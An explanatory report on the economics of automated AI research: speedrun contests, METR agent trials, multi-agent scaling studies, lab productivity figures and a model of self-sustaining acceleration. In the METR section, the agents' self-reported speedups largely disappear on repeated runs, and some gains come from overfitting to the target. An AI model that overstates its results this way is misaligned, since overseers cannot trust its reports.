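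How much training runs would delay automated AI research depends partly on how much the automated researchers can learn without a new one. A model can read notes, code and experimental results while it works, and may need little more for many projects. If it does need new training, every copy gets the new skill at once, while a laboratory has to train its human researchers individually. A company could use the experience of thousands of copies to teach the next model many skills in a single run, but any skill that builds on one of those would have to wait for a later run.

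## What the NanoGPT speedrun shows about returns to research effort

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public programming contest, lets researchers measure on a small scale how much progress extra research effort brings. Contributors try to train a language model with 124 million parameters as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model must reach a fixed accuracy at predicting web text it has not seen. Contributors can change the model's design, its training method and the code that runs it, and each accepted record becomes the starting point for the next. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

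The hardware and the target stay the same, so the gains come from algorithmic progress. Progress has been fairly regular, and a trial takes minutes. The model is tiny by commercial standards, but some of the methods work on much larger ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give the example of Muon, a new rule for updating a model's parameters. It came from work on the speedrun's code in October 2024 and cut training time there by 21 percent. The developers of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, later adopted it.

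### What one percent costs a person

In July 2026, METR estimated how much human work each further improvement takes. Two contributors, who had set 25 of the records between them, recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together gained 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours for each 1 percent. An AI judge that read the code changes for every record estimated 10 hours. The judge's total for the six records was 37 percent below the contributors' own, so METR scaled up the judge's estimates and settled on about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, 1 percent costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

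This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. One contributor also spent about 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas in general. Spreading those hours over that person's 18 records would add 28 hours to each and roughly double the time per record.

The cost of each further 1 percent speedup stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In the Jones law's terms, ideas did not become noticeably harder to find while efficiency doubled. If that were true more widely, r would be far above the estimates near 1 from Davidson and Houlden and from Tadepalli. METR doubts that the pattern holds more widely. Earlier records cost only about $200 per 1 percent, but most of them used known techniques, so other researchers had already done much of the work.

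The contributor with 18 records spent about $3,000 on chips in total, or $170 per record, compared with roughly $3,600 worth of labour per record. One of the two contributors told METR that a lack of ideas, rather than compute, had held them back. Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed, who work with far larger experiments, said that AI companies are held back more by compute than by ideas.

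### Six agents start from record 78

METR then had six AI models try to improve on record 78, which took about 86 seconds to train. Each model worked as an autonomous agent for up to five days, with 32 H100 chips for its experiments and a budget of up to about $10,000.

METR compares agents with people by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both would make the same progress. Below that budget, the agent makes more progress than a person for the same money, and above it, less. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, and the other four models' horizons were between $600 and $3,300. The table shows how the results for the best two models depend on the assumed cost of human progress.

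| Assumed human cost of a 1 percent gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, which is what one or two human records typically achieve.

The agents' own measurements suggested more progress. Training time varies from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by luck. When METR ran each claimed improvement at least 40 more times, all the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. The contest's maintainer would have accepted ideas worth about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other ideas worked only because the agent had tuned them to this exact target.

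Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, so free AI labour would have made those runs only 10 to 30 percent cheaper. Labour was nearly the whole cost for the human contributors. Labour's share of spending should fall like this when labour becomes cheap if labour and compute complement each other. But this is weak evidence about σ, because METR thinks its harness, the software through which the agents worked, was inefficient. The agents could use all 32 chips throughout and probably ran many wasteful experiments. A better harness would reduce the cost, but METR doubts it would produce larger gains. Even if experiments had been free, Opus 4.8's horizon could not have exceeded about $3,750, the human cost of a 1.5 percent gain.

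### Why a second run adds less

If an agent can find a 1 percent improvement more cheaply than a person, running it twice might seem to give 2 percent. Cunningham and Shetty explain why it need not. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can eventually reach all the apples, but an agent can reach only those below a certain height. If h is the share within the agent's reach, the share of apples still on the tree is

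h · e^(−r_H · x_H − r_A · x_A) + (1−h) · e^(−r_H · x_H)

- x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents.
- r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find unpicked apples.

Suppose the agent can reach 30 percent of the apples, r_A · x_A is 2 for one run, and no humans help. The first run picks 26 percent of all the apples, and the second picks another 3.5 percent. A thousand more runs would add about half a percent in total.

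Only total agent effort appears in the equation, so a thousand identical copies working together would do no better than one copy run a thousand times. Perfect coordination would not help either, because no copy can find the harder improvements. A more capable model can, so each new generation brings another one-time jump. Record 78 already included some improvements found by AI, which probably left less for METR's agents to find.

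Under full automation, AI can reach everything that human staff can, so h is 1 and this limit disappears. The low value of a second run today is therefore poor evidence of how much extra copies would add then. Those copies would still face duplicated work, scarce experiments and the limits on parallel work that Trammell describes.

### A 52-fold gain from an easier start

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports much larger gains on a similar task. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness tests. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

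The starting code probably explains much of the difference between Anthropic's result and METR's 1.5 percent. Speedrun contributors had already improved their code 78 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not represent a real-world gain in training speed. But the rise from 3 to 52 shows how much better the models have become at this kind of work.

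Results on both tasks may also overstate what agents could add to frontier research, because checking a change in these tasks takes little time and compute. An agent that can time its code within minutes can make up for poor research taste by trying hundreds of changes, as GPT-5.5 did with about 650 variants on the speedrun. By contrast, METR notes that confirming a new pretraining method on a frontier model may take millions of dollars' worth of compute, and Cunningham and Shetty suggest that this makes pretraining relatively hard for agents.

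In another Anthropic project, researchers asked Claude agents to find a way for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two people had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. Their method worked on this small test but did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

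### More agents for a fixed time

METR ran one agent per model, so its results do not show what a larger group would achieve. Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as the speedrun, for a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

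The experiment would have to distinguish losses caused by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. One way is to compare eight agents working for three hours each with one agent working for 24. Both use 24 agent-hours, so a worse result for the group would point to losses from parallel work.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in groups of different sizes on 30 machine-learning competitions. Each agent had its own chip and could build on the others' solutions. The table gives the average percentile rank among human competitors for each group size.

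| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Eight agents did slightly better in three hours than one did in 24, although the difference is within the margin of error, so there is no sign that dividing the work among eight agents reduced its value. Over 24 hours, however, eight agents did hardly better than four. Part of that levelling off may reflect the task's difficulty, since each step up the rankings means beating stronger competitors. Sharing results mattered a great deal. When eight agents worked without building on earlier solutions, they reached only 65.2 after 72 hours, close to the result for a single agent.

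This experiment increased labour and compute together. *ENPIRE* (2026) did too, giving each additional agent its own robot, and larger groups of agents found a reliable way to control the robots much sooner. Neither result shows what more agents would achieve with the same equipment.

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 100 agents 12 hours each on tasks such as speeding up chip code and writing formal proofs, and kept only the best result. When the agents worked independently, 20 of them achieved 60 to 94 percent of the improvement that about 100 did. Chance alone would produce roughly this pattern. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9.

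Agents did better when they exchanged notes, but only up to a certain team size. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues also tried a single large team, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten did 8 to 30 percent better than the team of 100. They attribute the large team's poor results to copying, which spreads good ideas in a small team but makes a large one converge on a single solution. The evidence about large teams is thin, because each team size had only one to five runs. The forum's index also showed the largest teams only recent and unread posts, so the software may have caused some of the largest teams' worse results.

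On three tasks, teams in which a manager agent assigned all the work did worse than teams without a manager, and worse than agents working independently. Workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. A company with 200,000 AI researchers might therefore do better with many small groups than with layers of AI managers.

Communication can make each agent in a small team more productive. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) compared teams of communicating agents with independent agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Three communicating agents solved as many games as 13 independent ones, and five solved as many as 33. The communicating agents were told to try different approaches and to copy another agent's only if it was clearly better. But the benefit came from only four of the 25 games,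 and independent agents did better when computing budgets were small. Teams also had no advantage on a set of programming tasks where it was hard to tell which partial solutions were better. Park and colleagues conclude that communication helps when agents can verify progress and have enough compute to build on it. In frontier research, progress is often hard to verify quickly and reliably.

### Faster agents, more chips and more thought per experiment

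Wang and colleagues varied how long agents worked, but none of these experiments changed how fast agents think. On one machine-learning task, doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for 6 hours gained 5.4 points. An agent that thought twice as fast for 6 hours could do as much thinking as in a 12-hour session, but it wouldn't have the extra time to run experiments, so it would probably gain very little on this task.

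This is the opposite of the usual assumption that making researchers faster helps more than adding researchers. Today's agents seem to run out of useful ideas in long sessions, whereas human researchers can keep making progress for months. The advantage of speed therefore depends on AI learning to sustain progress as humans do, which full automation would probably require.

Waiting for experiments also limits the value of speed. In *Athanor* (2026), AI agents spent four days doing research on post-training. They waited for experiments 87 percent of the time and worked for about 9 percent. Infinitely fast agents running the same experiments would have finished at most about 1.1 times as fast. The agents' computation made up 9 percent of the $11,800 cost, so the project could have afforded much more thinking about which experiments to run.

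More computing power does not necessarily help either. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which the same AI agent wrote research papers using either eight H100 chips or less powerful A6000s. The average quality score was slightly lower with the H100s, even though experiments took up most of the agents' time. The better hardware evidently did not make up for the papers' other weaknesses.

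*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that labour can save experiments. Its system uses a team of agents, nine by default, that criticise one another's proposals before running any of them. On a language-model training task similar to the speedrun, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65. Starting from a model that the team had already improved, the team found seven more improvements, while the single agent found none in 100 experiments.

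If nine agents provide nine times the labour, getting 1.9 times as much from each experiment implies an exponent of about 0.3 on the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden's median values for α and λ also multiply to 0.3. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the two systems differ in design as well as size. Neither shows whether the same relationship holds for hundreds or thousands of agents.

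## What AI laboratories measured in 2026

The AI companies' own research is a larger test than any contest. Their research labour has risen sharply since early 2025, and they can observe whether their progress has sped up with it. This is only a partial test of full automation, because people still choose the research directions and supervise most of the work. Most of the figures also come from the companies themselves, and outsiders cannot check them.

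### From code to progress at Anthropic

The table lists Anthropic's measurements, from the output of code to the pace of progress.

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May |
| Code per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8 in the second quarter |
| Staff's estimate of their output, relative to working without AI | Not given | 4 in March |
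| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August |
| Speed-up of overall AI progress due to AI | Not given | "Well short of" 2 in April |

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is measured in lines, regardless of their quality. Some of the extra code also serves projects that nobody would otherwise have started. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them, but the fixes, though useful, did not bring the next model forward by four years.

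The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world needs a plan to hit the brakes* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law would predict.

The estimate of 4 is the median answer from a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In METR's early 2025 experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had actually made them about 20 percent slower. The programmers' inexperience with the tools explains part of that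 error, and Anthropic's staff have far more practice.

The 26 percent comes from an index that Anthropic built from internal messages and other work records. Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude either leads or does large portions of the work under close direction in more than 90 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development. Humans are still involved in every area measured. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that Claude led 1 percent of the work in March, so the share rose to 26 percent within five months.

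If the 26 percent were a share of staff time, and having Claude lead that work freed all of it, staff could do about 1.35 times as much other work. A much larger gain would have to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together.

In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is more than seven times the 4,000 staff of NormalCorp, the company in Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment, but an agent that needs frequent direction contributes much less than a researcher.

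Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgement, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged which choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. This is an improvement in the skill that contributes most to the speed-up in the AI Futures Model, but it does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly.

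Anthropic published the estimate of overall progress in April, before some of the other figures, with the safety report for Mythos Preview. It said that AI had sped up engineering more than research judgement. Claude now leads a larger share of research than it did then, so the speed-up may also be larger.

### How eight times the code can mean less than twice the progress

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out how these figures could all be roughly right. The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

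Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time writing code and that AI has not helped with the other half. Under a Cobb-Douglas formula, the researcher uplift is then

U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that coding used to take. An uplift of 2.83 is worth as much as making every researcher 2.83 times faster at everything.

Research also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula that he credits to Greenblatt:

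overall speed-up = U^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast. Researchers would need an uplift of about 3.5 to double the pace. Kwa guesses that this could happen within about a year, and says it would basically require AI to do more than 90 percent of the coding.

Anthropic's estimate covers only the acceleration due to AI, not the effect of extra chips. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, total research effort would rise about fivefold, but Anthropic would report a speed-up of only 2.

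Kwa's estimate of the uplift hardly depends on how well coding can replace other research work. If the two are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5), researchers spend less of their time on code once it becomes quick to write. An eightfold rise in code output then implies that they write it 23 times as fast per hour, and the uplift is 2.75. If the two are very good substitutes (σ = 3), researchers spend nearly all their time on code, so a 4.2-fold gain per hour is enough, and the uplift is 3.07. The estimates are close partly by coincidence, because σ has almost no effect on the uplift when code output rises by a factor close to 7.4.

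The share of time that coding used to take matters more. If it was 30 percent instead of half, the uplift would be 1.9 and the overall speed-up 1.4. If it was 70 percent, the figures would be 4.3 and 2.2. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of the shares that people he asked found reasonable.

The quality of the code matters too. The table shows how different assumptions would change the result. The last column uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55.

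| Assumption | Researcher uplift | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Each line is worth as much as before | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code | 2.3 to 2.7 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| The same, and AI needs 1.83 times as many lines | 1.8 to 2.1 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Only 2.5 times as much useful code | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's staff are right about their fourfold gain | 4 | 2.1 |

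The factor of 1.83 is a very uncertain estimate from METR's early-2025 experiment, in which programmers wrote more lines when they could use AI. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested the figure of 2.5. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, most of the eightfold increase disappears.

Kwa doubts that longer code explains so much. Code output per person rose from 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period. His central estimate of the uplift is 2.5, which would speed up progress about 1.7-fold. But people may write more code because it has become more fun, or because they can now build small tools they don't really need, and both effects could have grown over the same months.

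The last row of the table conflicts with Anthropic's estimate for overall progress. Either the staff overestimated their gains, as Anthropic believes, or extra labour speeds up research less than Greenblatt's exponent implies.

Writing more code may increase finished work even less than Kwa assumes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. If the 2.8-fold rise in activity caused the 1.3-fold rise in releases, the exponent relating them is about a quarter, half of what Kwa assumes. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code would then mean an uplift of 1.7 and an overall speed-up of 1.3. Releases are a crude measure of research output, though, since one release can contain much more than another.

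### Why an uplift of 3 says little about full automation

An uplift of about 3 is too small to show how far labour can replace compute. The table compares that uplift with AutomatedCorp's 162-fold increase in effective labour, again assuming equal weights on labour and compute and no extra chips.

| Substitution between labour and compute | Speed-up with 2.83 times the labour | Speed-up with 162 times the labour |
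|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| σ ≈ 0.87 | 1.6 | 7.8 |
| σ = 1 | 1.7 | 12.7 |
| σ = 2 | 1.8 | 47 |

"Well short of" a doubling is compatible with nearly all the figures in the middle column, and Anthropic has not published its method.

With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, AutomatedCorp's labour would produce a speed-up of about 16, close to his guess of 20. But the 2026 figures cannot confirm that the exponent would stay the same after such a large further increase in labour.

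### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI claims in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The agents still need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

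Agents nevertheless do a large amount of work at OpenAI. Before June 2026, agents across the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day on agents, and researchers in the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000.

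If an agent's day of work were worth as much as a person's, research labour would have risen about fourfold. With Davidson and Houlden's median values for extra researchers, this fourfold rise would raise research effort about 1.5-fold. An agent's day could easily be worth more or less, since agents write code much faster than people but fail more often at long tasks.

OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since January 2025, when the company began counting. Its supply of compute had also grown significantly, so AI agents may account for only part of the increase. OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably not rise as fast as these measures, and that compute may limit research more as other obstacles shrink.

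A change in OpenAI's security rules provided weak evidence that chips are still scarce. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its new model, Astra. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra and similar models fell by 59 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the loss. OpenAI's researchers evidently found other uses for most of the chips within days, which is consistent with having more experiments in mind than they can run. However, companies rarely leave expensive chips idle, so the replacement experiments may have been much less valuable.

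### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A speed-up below 2 could still grow if each better model improved research enough to produce the next. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this feedback is at present. Progress keeps accelerating without extra chips or people if

a · b · c > 1

- a is the return to research, the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from one percent more research effort.
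- b is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
- c is how much AI capability rises when algorithms become more efficient.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. They set a at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. From the relationship between training compute and ECI, they estimate c at 6.5, so a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points.

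They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining parameter, b, so they calculate how large it would have to be for a one-point gain in ECI to lead to another gain of about one point. The answer is 1/6.5, which means that each ECI point raises research effort by about 15 percent. The additional research eventually makes algorithms about 15 percent more efficient, which raises the next model's score by 0.15 × 6.5 points, or about one.

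To estimate the actual gain per point, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. If AI gave researchers no uplift then and a fourfold uplift now, the uplift grew by about 9 percent per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). Each point of progress would then lead to only about 0.6 of another point, so the feedback would die away.

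The 9 percent is probably too high as an average for the period. It relies on the staff's estimate of a fourfold uplift, and it treats a gain in researchers' output as a gain in total research effort, which also depends on compute. With Greenblatt's exponent, a fourfold uplift raises research effort by only 4.9 percent per point, and Kwa's uplift of 2.83 raises it by 3.6 percent. Those figures are a quarter to a third of the threshold.

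But an average over 16 points is weak evidence of the latest point's effect. Code per person at Anthropic more than tripled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues expect b to keep rising as AI improves, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Keeping the other inputs the same, the published estimates of algorithmic progress give these results:

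| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small-scale pretraining) | 42% more |
| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 15% more |
| 10-fold (highest estimate for the entire training process) | 7% more |

At the highest rate, the 9 percent estimate would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but the lower figures of 3.6 and 4.9 percent would not. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They consider the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

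Full automation could also make b jump, because people's limited time would no longer hold research back. But b could later fall if experiments became the main constraint. A value below the threshold in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about b at a company whose AI does all the research.

### What the laboratories could publish

Spending figures would give another estimate of b. If a company buys its inputs in the cheapest mix, b equals γ · S, where S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers and γ is how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older studies imply that one ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30 percent more copies. For b to reach 15 percent, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget, and possibly all of it, on running AI researchers.

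OpenAI has still not made public what share of its research compute coding agents use, but in July 2026 it disclosed that this share had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have been 1 percent or less at the start of that period, and it could now be anywhere from a tiny fraction to most of the total.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish this share, along with figures on experiment compute, total research spending and the compute used to train models since 2024. Companies would have to work out their own adjustment for price changes in their spending, because no existing price index fits a mix of chips, which get cheaper quickly, and wages, which do not. Headcounts should distinguish researchers from engineers and senior staff from junior staff.

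Other requests concern what AI contributes directly. Companies could report what share of their technical advances AI produced. They could also report how well AI agents working alone solve real problems in training language models, compared with people and with mixed teams on the same budget. A randomised trial that gives some staff a more capable model than others would measure the benefit of the better model without relying on staff's own estimates of their productivity. To estimate b, companies would still have to work out how much the extra output sped up research as a whole.
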